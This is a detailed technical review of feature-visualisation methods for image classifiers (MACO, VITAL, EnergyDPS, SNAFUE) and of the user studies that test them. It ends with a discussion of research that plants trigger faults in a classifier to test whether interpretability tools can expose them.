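The magnitude r is the strength of the wave, and the phase φ is an angle that determines where its crests fall. In a photograph of a picket fence, the wave that repeats at the spacing of the pickets has a high magnitude, and its phase determines where the pickets stand. A sharp edge appears where waves of many frequencies rise together. If the waves shift relative to one another, the edge disappears, even though their magnitudes are unchanged.

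Fel and colleagues left the phase free because, according to the perception research they cite, people recognise objects by phase and not by magnitude. That research is less unanimous than they suggest. In the title of one of the five studies, Guyader and colleagues (2004) call rapid scene categorisation "an amplitude-based process", and amplitude is another word for magnitude.

### Too much fine detail

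The older method boosts low frequencies but doesn't prevent high ones from growing. Fel and colleagues used it to make ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with a vision transformer, then averaged the magnitude of each frequency across the images. The synthetic images had far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet's photographs. The researchers did not observe this in older networks such as LeNet and VGG. They suggest that the low-frequency boost stops working in very deep networks, and report that adding more random transformations does not solve the problem.

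### The procedure

MACO sets the magnitudes to their average over real photographs and optimises only the phases:

φ* = arg max E[ a(τ(F⁻¹(re^{iφ}))) ], with r = average of |F(x)| over real images x

F is the Fourier transform and F⁻¹ its inverse, a is the unit's activation, and E is the average over random transformations τ. The procedure has six steps:

1. Compute the average magnitude of each frequency over a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet. This is necessary only once.
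2. Draw a random phase between −π and π for every frequency.
3. Combine the magnitudes and phases into an image with the inverse Fourier transform.
4. Take a random crop, covering about 25% of the image on average, resize it and add a little random noise.
5. Compute how the activation depends on each phase, and change the phases slightly in the direction that raises it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5. Fel and colleagues used 256 steps.

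MACO does not need the penalty R(x) or its weight λ, because no step can change the magnitudes. It also halves the number of values to optimise. It restores the fixed norm of Erhan and colleagues' original method, because the sum of an image's squared pixel values depends only on its magnitudes. The paper does not mention this last consequence.

### The transparency mask

A fixed magnitude also has a drawback. The waves keep their full strength even if the unit responds only to something small, so the rest of the image has to contain something too. Fel and colleagues note that feature visualisations often include repeated patterns and unimportant elements, which can mislead a viewer. They therefore add a mask that fades out the regions the optimisation hardly used:

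α = Σ |∂a/∂xₙ|, summed over all steps n

Here xₙ is the image at step n, and the derivative measures how strongly the activation depends on each pixel. Pixels with a high total stay opaque, and those with a low total become transparent. The mask needs almost no extra computation, because optimising the phases already requires these derivatives.

The mask shows where small changes would have affected the activation during the optimisation. That is a reasonable guide to what matters in the finished image, but it doesn't measure how much each region contributes to the final activation.

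### Natural frequencies and natural content

The procedure starts from a random image that already has exactly the average frequency magnitudes of real photographs, yet it looks like cloudy noise and shows no object. An image can therefore have a natural spectrum without any natural content, and everything recognisable in the result must come from the phases.

Fixing the spectrum limits the total amount of fine detail, and sets the overall contrast and how similar neighbouring pixels are on average. The image therefore cannot consist mostly of speckle, as unconstrained ones do. But photographs contain some fine detail, so the spectrum allows some, and the optimisation can arrange it into a pattern that activates the unit but means nothing to a person. The spectrum also doesn't restrict what appears together, so an image with average magnitudes can show an eye without a face, or five overlapping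 beaks.

The constraint can also exclude patterns the unit responds to. Suppose a unit detects fine, regular stripes. A photograph full of such stripes has an unusually high magnitude at one frequency, but the average over many photographs does not, so MACO cannot draw stripes that strong across the whole image. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a visualisation may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal some features, including spurious ones.

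*Feature Accentuation* used MACO to edit photographs. It fixed the Fourier magnitudes at those of the photograph being edited, which should suit that photograph better than average magnitudes would. The results were still slightly noisier and lower in contrast than with the older Fourier parameterisation, and the paper suggests that MACO is too constrained for this purpose.

### Why not use a learned generator?

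A learned generator can provide natural content as well as natural frequencies. If G is the generator and c its input, the optimisation looks for:

c* = arg max a(G(c)), and the visualisation is G(c*)

The image depends on both the generator and the network being inspected. If it shows a complete face, a viewer cannot tell whether the unit responds to the whole face or only to the eyes, with the generator supplying the rest. Fel and colleagues consider the two contributions impossible to separate, so they use a weaker prior and accept less realistic images.

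MACO also takes information from real photographs, but much less of it. The average spectrum contains the strength of each frequency but not where anything is in the image. It therefore cannot add a face around an eye, but it can add texture, which is why the mask is useful.

The objection concerns what a picture can prove about the network and doesn't settle how much the picture helps people. Natural exemplars also contain much that the unit ignores, yet people have predicted activations better with them than with synthetic images. A generator's pictures might help for the same reason. Fel and colleagues did not test this, and they left generators out of their image-quality comparisons because a method trained to produce realistic images will inevitably score better on realism.

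### Scores for the images

The comparisons cover a ResNet, a vision transformer (ViT) and FlexiViT, a ViT that can work with tiles of different sizes. MACO's images were closer than the older method's to real photographs of the intended class on both measures of realism.

Fel and colleagues also tested the images on six other classifiers. They recognised the intended class in 82% to 97% of the images MACO made with the ResNet, and in 20% to 64% of those the older method made with it. This is good evidence that MACO's images contain more than patterns peculiar to one network, although networks trained on similar photographs may share some peculiarities.

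To see which parts of the method matter, the researchers removed them one after another for FlexiViT. In the table below, plausibility is the distance between a synthetic image and real photographs of its class, measured in the network's intermediate layers. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the whole collection of synthetic images with real ones. Lower is better for both. The last column gives the class score that the image was meant to maximise.

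| Version | Plausibility distance | FID | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete MACO | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without the mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Without the mask and cropping | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Without the mask, cropping and noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Older method | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Older method without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

The fourth row shows results for the fixed spectrum alone, without the cropping and noise transformations. These images scored slightly better on plausibility than the older method's images without transformations, and slightly worse on FID. By these measures, fixing the spectrum does little on its own, and most of the improvement appears only when cropping and noise are added. The fixed spectrum may still matter in combination with them, since transformations improved MACO's FID by about twice as much as the older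 method's.

More realistic versions also tended to have lower class scores. Fel and colleagues conclude that this is a trade-off, and that plausible images do not necessarily maximise the network's response. They also caution that none of these scores measures whether the images help people.

### The human study

In September 2023, Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people on Prolific, a website for online studies, to test this with the patch task of Zimmermann and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions: the older method's images, MACO with the mask, MACO without it, or no visualisations. Those in the first three conditions saw four visualisations per unit.

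Each participant judged units from VGG16 (an older convolutional network), ResNet50 and ViT. The units came from the output layer, where each stands for a class, such as peacock, hot dog or cowboy boot. With 19 classes and three networks, each participant did 57 trials and received no feedback after the practice phase.

In the original task's query images, the second patch goes where it leaves the activation highest. For these output units, that was often the background, which gave the answer away. In a pilot with 42 people, even those who saw no visualisations were right 83% of the time. The researchers therefore placed the second patch on another object or on a different part of the same object.

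They excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174. If everyone had been guessing, at most 5% should have scored that low, but 9% did, so some probably misunderstood the task. Still, the rule excludes people based on the outcome the study measures, and the paper does not report how many were excluded from each condition.

The analysis used a logistic regression that allows for differences between participants and between classes. It expresses effects as differences in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer. The third column below converts these differences into the factor by which the odds increase. The p-values are adjusted for multiple comparisons.

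| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Odds multiplied by | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO without mask, against no visualisations | 0.92 | 2.5 | < .0001 |
| MACO with mask, against no visualisations | 0.69 | 2.0 | < .0001 |
| MACO without mask, against older method | 0.66 | 1.9 | < .0001 |
| MACO with mask, against older method | 0.43 | 1.5 | .005 |
| ResNet50, against ViT | 0.49 | 1.6 | < .0001 |
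| VGG16, against ViT | 0.35 | 1.4 | < .0001 |
| ResNet50, against VGG16 | 0.13 | 1.1 | .056 |

The paper shows the accuracies only in a chart. The regression implies, for example, that someone who would be right 60% of the time without visualisations would be right about 66% of the time with the older method, 75% with masked MACO images and 79% with unmasked ones. The difference between the older method and no visualisations was not significant. Neither was the difference between the two versions of MACO, so the study provides no evidence that the mask helps people.

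MACO's advantage is large enough to matter, but its source is less clear. The older method used ten kinds of transformation and MACO used cropping and noise, so the images differed in more than their spectrum. VGG16 would have been a useful test, because Fel and colleagues had seen no excess of high frequencies in VGG. If the fixed spectrum explains MACO's advantage, that advantage should be smallest on VGG16.

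The paper's regression assumes that MACO gives the same advantage on all three networks. It was chosen over one that let the advantage vary, using a criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity, but the scores were almost tied at 11,481 and 11,482 (lower is better). The gain holds for the three networks taken together, but the paper reports no test for each one separately. It therefore doesn't establish that MACO helps with the deeper networks in particular, although people found ViT the hardest to predict overall.

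Output units are also a special case because they stand for named classes. A participant who recognises a peacock in the visualisation can look for the copy that leaves the peacock visible, but a unit in the middle of a network may not correspond to anything with a name. In his thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), Fel suggests repeating the study with meaningful directions in a layer's activations, because single units can be polysemantic.

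### No comparison with real photographs

The experiment shows that people predict better with MACO's images than with older synthetic ones. None of the four groups saw natural exemplars, so it does not show whether people predict as well with MACO's images as with photographs. Exemplars and the older visualisations did equally well in the original patch experiment, but that experiment used different networks, units and patches, so the comparison between MACO and photographs cannot be inferred from it. Photographs might do very well with output units, since a few pictures of peacocks would identify the class at once.

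Colin and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when MACO images replaced some of the photographs. This is the closest evidence, but it doesn't settle the question either.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) described MACO as probably the latest method for making feature visualisations resemble natural images. *VITAL* (2025) had already proposed a newer one, arguing that existing methods often produce unrecognisable images with repetitive patterns.

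## Building synthetic images from the statistics of real ones

MACO takes only the average strength of each frequency from real photographs. Two newer methods use much more information from real images. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, ICCV 2025) builds an image whose activations inside the network resemble those of real images. EnergyDPS (2026) steers a generator that has learned to produce photographs. People rate the images from both methods as clearer than MACO's, but there is much less evidence that these images help anyone predict what the network will do.

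### Matching activations by sorting

Ordinary feature visualisation rewards anything that raises a unit's activation, including further copies of the same pattern, so a unit for beaks can end up with a picture full of beaks. VITAL does not maximise the activation at all. It works in four steps:

1. Choose 50 real reference images. For an output unit, these are random photographs of its class. For a unit further inside the network, they are the small crops that activate it most strongly, each from a different photograph.
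2. Run the references through the network and record the activations of every channel in a few layers.
3. Run an image of random noise through the same layers.
4. Change the pixels so that the image's activations become more like those of the references, and repeat steps 3 and 4.

The references show their beaks in different places, so VITAL cannot compare activations position by position. It sorts them first. Suppose a channel responds to beaks and outputs four numbers, one for each quarter of the image. Two references give (0, 8, 1, 1) and (6, 0, 2, 0), so each has one clear beak. Sorted from high to low, these become (8, 1, 1, 0) and (6, 2, 0, 0), and their average is (7, 1.5, 0.5, 0). The synthetic image has something beak-like in every quarter. VITAL assigns the highest target to the quarter with the highest current activation, the second highest to the next, and so on:

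| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current activation | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Rank | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Target | 1.5 | 0.5 | 7 | 0 |

The quantity to reduce is the average squared difference between the current activations z and the targets t:

L = (1/n) Σ (zᵢ − tᵢ)²

Here L is (12.25 + 12.25 + 1 + 9)/4, or about 8.6. Reducing L strengthens the beak in the bottom left and fades the other three. VITAL sums this loss over channels and layers and adds small penalties for total variation and large pixel values.

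Sorting discards positions, so an image can contain the right amount of everything in the wrong arrangement. Deeper layers restore some of the order because they respond to larger structures, but Görgün and colleagues report that the images still sometimes lack spatial coherence, particularly for objects without a rigid shape, such as the Persian cat among their failed examples.

The result also depends on the reference images. When the researchers mixed 20 photographs from other classes into the reference set for each ResNet50 class, CLIP recognised the intended class in 47% of the synthetic images, down from 67%. ResNet50 itself still recognised it in 99.9%, so its classifications did not show that the images had become less clear.

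### Removing background that merely co-occurs

Many photographs of birds include grass. If a unit responds to beaks, the image crops that activate it most strongly may also contain grass, and an image synthesised to match their activations would then show grass too. For units inside the network, VITAL therefore weights each activation by its relevance to the unit.

VITAL computes these weights with layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the unit's activation backwards through the network, layer by layer, giving each earlier activation a share according to how much it contributed. It then matches the products A ⊙ R, where A contains the activations and R their relevance. Suppose a beak channel has an activation of 7 and a relevance of 0.9, while a grass channel has an activation of 6 and a relevance of 0.05. The products are 6.3 and 0.3, so the synthetic image needs a beak but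 hardly any grass.

This partly answers the objection that a strong prior brings back misleading correlations. How well it does so depends on the accuracy of the relevance scores, which are estimates of what the network uses.

Görgün and colleagues found that relevance weights can make images for output units harder to read. With the weights, the image for agaric, a mushroom, concentrated on the cap. Without them, it showed more of the mushroom, including parts that mattered less to the classifier. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between readability and faithfulness to the network, and their standard method for output units leaves the weights out.

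### The ratings of VITAL's images

The main user study had 58 volunteers and three parts:

| Part | What participants saw | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The name of a class and visualisations of it, for 10 classes | Rated the match from 1 to 5 | VITAL received roughly ten times as many high ratings (4 or 5) as other methods |
| 2 | Real crops that strongly activate an inner unit and visualisations of it, for 10 units | Rated the match from 1 to 5 | VITAL again received roughly ten times as many high ratings, here compared with MACO |
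| 3 | A visualisation without a class name, for 9 classes | Described it in a word or short phrase | Median similarity to the class name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL |

*VITAL* reports the ratings for the first two parts only in charts. For the third, the researchers used a language model to measure how similar each description was to the class name. The lowest-scoring 5% of VITAL's images had similarities of up to about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for MACO and DeepInversion, an older method that works only for output classes.

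The second part measures almost exactly what VITAL optimises. VITAL builds its image from the crops that activate the unit most, and participants rate how well the image matches crops that activate the unit strongly. MACO does not use those crops. A method that returned one of them would probably score close to 5, although it would explain nothing beyond what the crops already show. The ratings usefully confirm that VITAL reproduces the look of its references, but they are a poor way to compare it with MACO.

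The third part is more informative because participants had to work out the subject themselves. Each person saw only one method's image for each class, so a clear picture could not help them name an unclear one. But this part covers only output units, which have a correct name. A person who writes "espresso" has identified the class but may not have learned which parts of the photograph the classifier relies on.

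### A small test of prediction

Görgün and colleagues also ran a second study with 42 people, using the patch task of Zimmermann and colleagues. It covered four output units and nine randomly selected inner units of ResNet50. The percentages correspond to 42 answers per method for output units and 126 for inner units, which gives these counts:

| Method | Correct, output units | Correct, inner units |
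|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 42 of 42 (100%) | 120 of 126 (95.2%) |
| DeepInversion | 42 of 42 (100%) | not applicable |
| MACO | 39 of 42 (92.9%) | 112 of 126 (88.9%) |
| Older Fourier method | 38 of 42 (90.5%) | 110 of 126 (87.3%) |

This is the best evidence that VITAL helps people predict a network's behaviour, but it is limited. For inner units, VITAL's lead over MACO comes from eight answers. A simple test gives a p-value of about .06, but it treats all the answers as independent, even though each person contributed several.

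The trials also seem to have been easy, since participants shown the older kind of feature visualisation scored far higher than those in the original patch experiment. Participants may have been able to infer answers from the position of the second patch, as they could in the pilot for the MACO study. Görgün and colleagues report no group without visualisations, so their scores do not show how much any of the images helped.

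The MACO images may also have been worse than the method can produce. Görgün and colleagues found that ResNet50 assigned the intended class to only 29% of the MACO images made for it. In Fel and colleagues' tests, other classifiers assigned the intended class to most of the images that MACO made with a ResNet. Different settings or ways of presenting the images to the classifiers could explain the gap.

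### Staying as close as possible to natural images

VITAL matches the activations of chosen references. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from natural images as a whole and ask how a feature would reshape them. Let p be the distribution of natural images, meaning how probable each image is, and a(x) the feature's activation for image x. They look for a new distribution q that changes p as little as possible while reaching a required average activation m:

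minimise KL(q‖p), subject to E_q[a(x)] ≥ m

E_q is the average over images drawn from q. KL(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as q favours images that are rare under p. The solution is:

q_β(x) = p(x)e^{βa(x)}/Z

The number β is larger when m is higher, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each image keeps its natural probability, multiplied by a factor that increases with its activation. To see why no other distribution does better, one can rewrite the divergence for any q:

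KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + βE_q[a(x)] − ln Z

We can choose β so that q_β has an average activation of exactly m. The second term is then at least βm for any q that meets the requirement, and the first term is zero only when q is q_β.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose a feature responds strongly to tennis balls and weakly to tennis courts, and β is 1:

| Kind of image | Natural share | Activation | Natural share × e^activation | New share |
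|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | 0 | 0.90 | 29.5% |
| Court without a ball | 9% | 2 | 0.67 | 21.8% |
| Ball | 1% | 5 | 1.48 | 48.7% |

The average activation rises from 0.23 to about 2.9. Most samples now show balls, but some still show courts, so someone who looks at several can also learn about the weaker response. Zhou and colleagues show a real feature of this kind, whose synthetic images change from court-like surfaces to a tennis ball as the activation increases.

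Activation maximisation instead searches for the image that maximises a(x) − λR(x). The most probable outcome can be very unlike a typical one. If a coin lands on heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but that sequence will almost never occur. Zhou and colleagues argue that optimised images are atypical in the same way. They also criticise dataset searches that keep only images above a threshold, because a small change in the threshold can replace many of the examples.

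### From the formula to pictures

Nobody can write down the distribution of natural images, so EnergyDPS uses a diffusion model instead, a network trained to turn random noise into realistic images by removing the noise in many small steps. At each step, EnergyDPS estimates what the finished image will look like, then shifts the current image slightly in the direction computed to raise the feature's activation. This only approximates sampling from q_β, because exact sampling would require a correction that is too hard to compute.

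A diffusion model is a learned generator, so Fel and colleagues' concern that the generator's contribution is hard to separate from the network's applies fully here. Zhou and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the generator by replacing their ImageNet generator with one trained only on faces. An automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and they conclude that a generator trained on a narrow range of images can distort the explanation. They also acknowledge that even a broadly trained one may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that influence the network.

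*Diffexplainer* (Pennisi and colleagues, 2024), their closest competitor, also uses a diffusion model, adjusting its text prompt until the generated images activate the chosen unit. In Pennisi and colleagues' own user study, 100 computer science students rated how closely explanation images resembled highlighted parts of real ones. DiffExplainer averaged 3.08 out of 5, and an older optimisation method averaged 2.40.

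Searching through prompts works well for output classes, which have names. Zhou and colleagues argue that it works less well for features inside a network, which may not correspond to anything a prompt can describe. They prove that restricting the search to prompts can never bring the images closer to the natural distribution at the same average activation. That would be true of any restriction, and the proof does not show how much further from the natural distribution the images end up in practice.

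### The blinded pilot

Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS, MACO and DiffExplainer on 100 randomly chosen features from a sparse autoencoder variant trained on one layer of DINOv3. They adjusted each method so that its images activated a feature about as strongly as the four ImageNet photographs that activated it most. For each feature and method, raters saw a grid of four synthetic images without the method's name. They described what the images had in common and scored how clearly they could see it, from 1 (not really visible) to 4 (very clear).

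There were six raters, four people and two AI models:

| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Human 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Human 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Human 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| Average of the four people | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average score, but the size of its lead over MACO is much less certain. Among the four people, the lead ranges from 0.13 to 2.55 points and averages 0.86, which falls to 0.30 without the third person. The paper highlights human averages of 1.92 for MACO, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 2.92 for EnergyDPS, but these match the scores of the first three people only. Including the fourth puts MACO ahead of DiffExplainer and leaves EnergyDPS first.

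The researchers also measured how much the six descriptions of each set varied, giving more weight to those with higher clarity scores. The variance was 0.292 for MACO, 0.264 for DiffExplainer and 0.251 for EnergyDPS, so the raters agreed most about EnergyDPS, though only slightly more than about DiffExplainer.

### Clear pictures and correct predictions

The raters judged whether four pictures shared a visible subject, and did not have to predict anything about DINOv3. Their agreement shows that they saw the same thing in the pictures, but not that the feature responds to it, because a generator can supply a subject that has little to do with the feature. Raters agreed more about DiffExplainer's images than about MACO's, for example, yet Zhou and colleagues found that DiffExplainer's images often departed from the content of the photographs that activated the feature most strongly.

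In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues steered EnergyDPS with a feature and a text prompt describing a great white shark together. Across four samples, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the match with the prompt rose from 4 to 41, and the content of the images changed markedly. They use this result to argue against adding outside objectives. It also shows that a high activation does not guarantee that the feature responds to a picture's most obvious subject. If all four images in a grid showed a clear shark, raters could give them full marks and describe them identically, even if the feature did not respond to sharks.

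In earlier studies, participants' ratings had not always matched their accuracy. Borowski and colleagues' participants predicted well with feature visualisations that they did not find especially intuitive, and Colin and colleagues' participants were most confident about the network on which they clicked least accurately.

Low clarity ratings are still a good reason to reject a method, because four images are unlikely to help anyone if nobody can see anything in common among them. High ratings identify methods worth testing on prediction. Ratings also take little effort to collect. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students without specialist knowledge judged whether features were interpretable by answering "yes", "maybe" or "no", which took each of them about two hours.

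### The missing comparison with real exemplars

Neither study gave any group real images as an alternative to the synthetic ones. In the second part of VITAL's main study, participants judged the synthetic images against real crops. The EnergyDPS pilot used the four photographs that activated the feature most strongly to set the target activation. The paper's figures show these photographs beside the synthetic images, but nobody rated them.

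Anyone using these methods already has dataset exemplars to inspect, because VITAL needs a unit's strongest crops before it can visualise an inner unit, and Zhou and colleagues needed the strongest photographs to choose their activation level. They report that searching ImageNet took 4,252 seconds per feature on their hardware, compared with 96 seconds for an EnergyDPS image. But one pass through the dataset yields the activations of every feature in the layer, so spread over the 100 features in the pilot, it would take about 43 seconds each.

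A fair test would randomly assign people to see natural exemplars, VITAL images, EnergyDPS images, MACO images or no images. All groups should be tested on the same units, and those shown images should see the same number. For VITAL, the exemplars should be some of the crops used to make the synthetic image, to test whether the image adds anything to them. Another group should see exemplars and synthetic images together, as a researcher would in practice.

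Participants would then predict the network's response to new photographs. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) defines interpretability as how well a person can predict where a feature will activate in an image they have not seen. The photographs should produce moderate activations as well as extreme ones. Some should show only one of two things that usually occur together, such as a beak without grass or grass without a beak, because a synthetic image that isolates the cause could help participants more than the exemplars in these cases.

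Such a study would have to be much larger than VITAL's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 85% correct, it would need about 900 answers per group, even if every answer were independent.

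## Finding planted faults that the available data do not show

In the first comparison by Borowski and colleagues, natural exemplars helped people predict activations for photographs from the same dataset. Someone inspecting a network may also want to know how it will fail on inputs that nobody has collected. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that synthesis is better suited to this, because searching a dataset can only return what it contains. They planted 12 faults in an image classifier, each linking a trigger in the image to a wrong label, and tested whether people could identify the triggers from the output of nine synthesis methods.

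### Three types of trigger

The classifier was a ResNet-50 for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It had four triggers of each type:

- Patch triggers are small pictures stuck onto a photograph. A smiley emoji, for example, makes the network label almost any photograph a bullfrog.
- Style triggers change the texture and colours of the whole photograph. When the researchers repainted photographs in the style of elephant skin, the network labelled them ice cream.
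- Natural-feature triggers are ordinary objects in the scene. A photograph with a fork in it may get the label "cicada".

Half of the patch and style triggers work only on photographs of one class. For instance, a green star makes the network classify a wallet as an orangutan.

Nobody has a complete list of the faults in an ordinary network, so it is hard to tell whether an inspector has found a real one. When researchers plant a fault, they know its cause. For example, if they make a network label images containing a fork as "cicada", they can mark "fork" as right and any other answer as wrong. The tasks about single units lacked this check on causes.

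### The survey

For each trigger, the researchers produced 100 images with each method and kept the ten that best met the method's objective. Participants saw these ten images and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The options were pictures for patch and style triggers and words for natural-feature triggers. The wrong options resembled the trigger in colour or meaning, which made the choice moderately difficult.

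Each of the nine methods had its own survey of 100 people, and a tenth survey showed the images from all nine together. In total, 1,000 people took part, each in only one survey. Every survey included an easy question to check attention, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who got it wrong.

Four of the methods were versions of feature visualisation. Two maximised the output unit for the wrong label, and two maximised units in the layer before the output. In each pair, one version used the Fourier parameterisation and the other used a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position and tends to produce smooth shapes.

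The other five methods look for something that produces the wrong label when added to a photograph. TABOR reconstructs triggers, and its developers had used it successfully on triggers of a few pixels. The adversarial patch method optimises the pixels of a patch that should work wherever it is pasted. Robust feature-level adversaries have the same aim but use a learned image generator to make the patch. One version adjusts the generator's internal activations, and the other retrains it. The ninth method, SNAFUE, uses synthetic patches to find real images with a similar effect.

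The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four triggers of each type and over all 12.

| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Inner units, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Output unit, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Inner units, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Output unit, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
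| Feature-level adversary, adjusted generator | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Feature-level adversary, retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

No method reached 50% on average, though individual scores ranged from complete failure to near-perfect. With the retrained generator, all 100 people identified the sandwich trigger and 96 identified the apple, but only one identified the fork.

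All nine methods did badly on style triggers, averaging 14%, barely above guessing. Style triggers produced the wrong label in 82% to 100% of test photographs, so weak faults do not explain the low scores. Natural-feature triggers worked only 31% to 43% of the time, yet the best methods scored highest on them. An everyday object is easier to draw and to recognise than a change of texture across a whole picture.

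Some of the scores for single triggers are misleading. TABOR scored 45% for the jellybean style, although its images looked essentially like random noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that people who saw nothing useful still had to choose, so they picked the option the noise most resembled. Such choices can also push a score below chance. Nobody chose elephant skin after seeing the CPPN images of the output unit. If 100 people guessed at random, the probability that none of them would choose it is about two in a million.

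### Inner units and output units

With the CPPN, images of inner units scored 24% and images of the output unit scored 37%. With the Fourier parameterisation, both scored 12%, so only the CPPN results are evidence that inner units did worse.

Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger by a pattern across many units. If so, images of ten individual units would include many that have little to do with the trigger. The way the researchers chose the units may also have contributed. They doubled each unit's activation on validation images and kept the ten units that most raised the output for the wrong label. A unit that responds only to the trigger would be near zero on photographs without it, and doubling its activation would barely change the output, so the procedure could miss the most relevant unit. The software also sometimes failed to produce an image of an inner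 unit.

The Fourier versions are close to the method that Borowski and colleagues tested, and here they were no better than guessing. The CPPN version has the same objective but draws the image differently, and it scored three times as high for the output unit. A poor result with one kind of feature visualisation is therefore weak evidence against the others.

The two methods that used a generator had the highest averages, but the benchmark favours them because the researchers chose triggers that most people would recognise, and a generator trained on photographs tends to draw recognisable things. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which invited others to improve on these results, predicted for this reason that strongly regularised methods would do well. The generator methods could rank below the others on a fault triggered by a pattern that people would not recognise.

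### Showing everything at once

The combined survey had the highest average, 49%, though its lead over the best single method was not statistically significant. For each of the eight patch and natural-feature triggers, at least one single method scored 69% or more, and the best single method for each trigger averaged 89%, compared with 70% for the combined survey. Choosing the best method after seeing the results exaggerates the advantage of single methods, but the gap is large enough to suggest that poor images distracted people from good ones. Inspectors have the same problem because they don't know in advance which method will reveal a given fault.

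In other ways the survey was easier than real inspection. The researchers specified in advance which wrong label the methods should target and, where it mattered, which class of photograph the trigger affected. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar network might have to examine all 1,000 outputs, without a list of eight possible answers for each. Casper and colleagues add that planted faults tend to be unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find.

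### SNAFUE: synthetic images as a guide to real ones

SNAFUE stands for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings. It combines the two kinds of evidence, because synthesis guides the search but the person sees real images. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, describe the procedure:

1. Synthesise ten patches that make the network give the wrong label when pasted into photographs.
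2. Run these patches and 265,457 real images through the network, and record the activations of the layer before the output. Each image now has a vector.
3. Compare the vector u of each real image with the vector v of each synthetic patch.
4. Keep the 300 real images most similar to any synthetic patch. Leave out images for which the wrong label is already among the network's ten most likely classes, since a picture of a bullfrog would reveal nothing new about the label "bullfrog".
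5. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs at random positions, and keep the ten that raise the network's confidence in the wrong label most.

The comparison in the third step uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Before this comparison, the method gives less weight to synthetic patches that worked poorly and to activations that vary widely among the ten patches, so the comparison relies mostly on what the successful patches have in common.

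SNAFUE's last step tests whether adding an image changes the label, whereas an ordinary natural exemplar shows only that a photograph and a high activation occur together. The ten final images can still be ambiguous. In one case, they were supposed to show what makes the network confuse two breeds of dog, but several had brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass in common, and nothing in the images showed which of these mattered.

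Casper and colleagues first tried SNAFUE on faults that nobody had planted. It found, for example, that adding a cat to a photograph of an envelope can make the network call it a carton. Across 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes, 6.9% of the real patches produced the intended wrong label at least half of the time, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from photographs of the target class.

The method did much worse on 100 pairs of unrelated classes, each made up of an item of clothing and something from traffic. Only one of 1,000 real patches worked on at least half of the photographs, whereas the synthetic patches usually did. The real images produced activations similar to those of the synthetic patches but did not have the same effect. Either the collection had no good match, or the synthetic patches worked partly through patterns that real images lack.

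In the survey of planted faults, SNAFUE starts from the same kind of patch that the adjusted generator draws, but replaces it with real images. This replacement lowered accuracy only from 80% to 77% for natural-feature triggers, but from 51% to 29% for patch triggers. Forks and apples are common in photographs, while a collection may contain nothing like a particular sticker. Even when the researchers added the four actual patch triggers to the collection, SNAFUE included the right one in its final ten images only twice.

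### Could real examples have revealed the faults?

The claim that synthesis can find what natural exemplars cannot rests on argument. The study did not measure the difference, because none of its ten surveys showed people natural exemplars alone.

For patch and style triggers, the argument holds if the inspector has only clean data. If the dataset has no picture of a wolf with a smiley emoji stuck onto it, no ranking of its photographs will bring one up. Synthesis did help here, since 97 of 100 people identified the emoji from CPPN images of the output unit.

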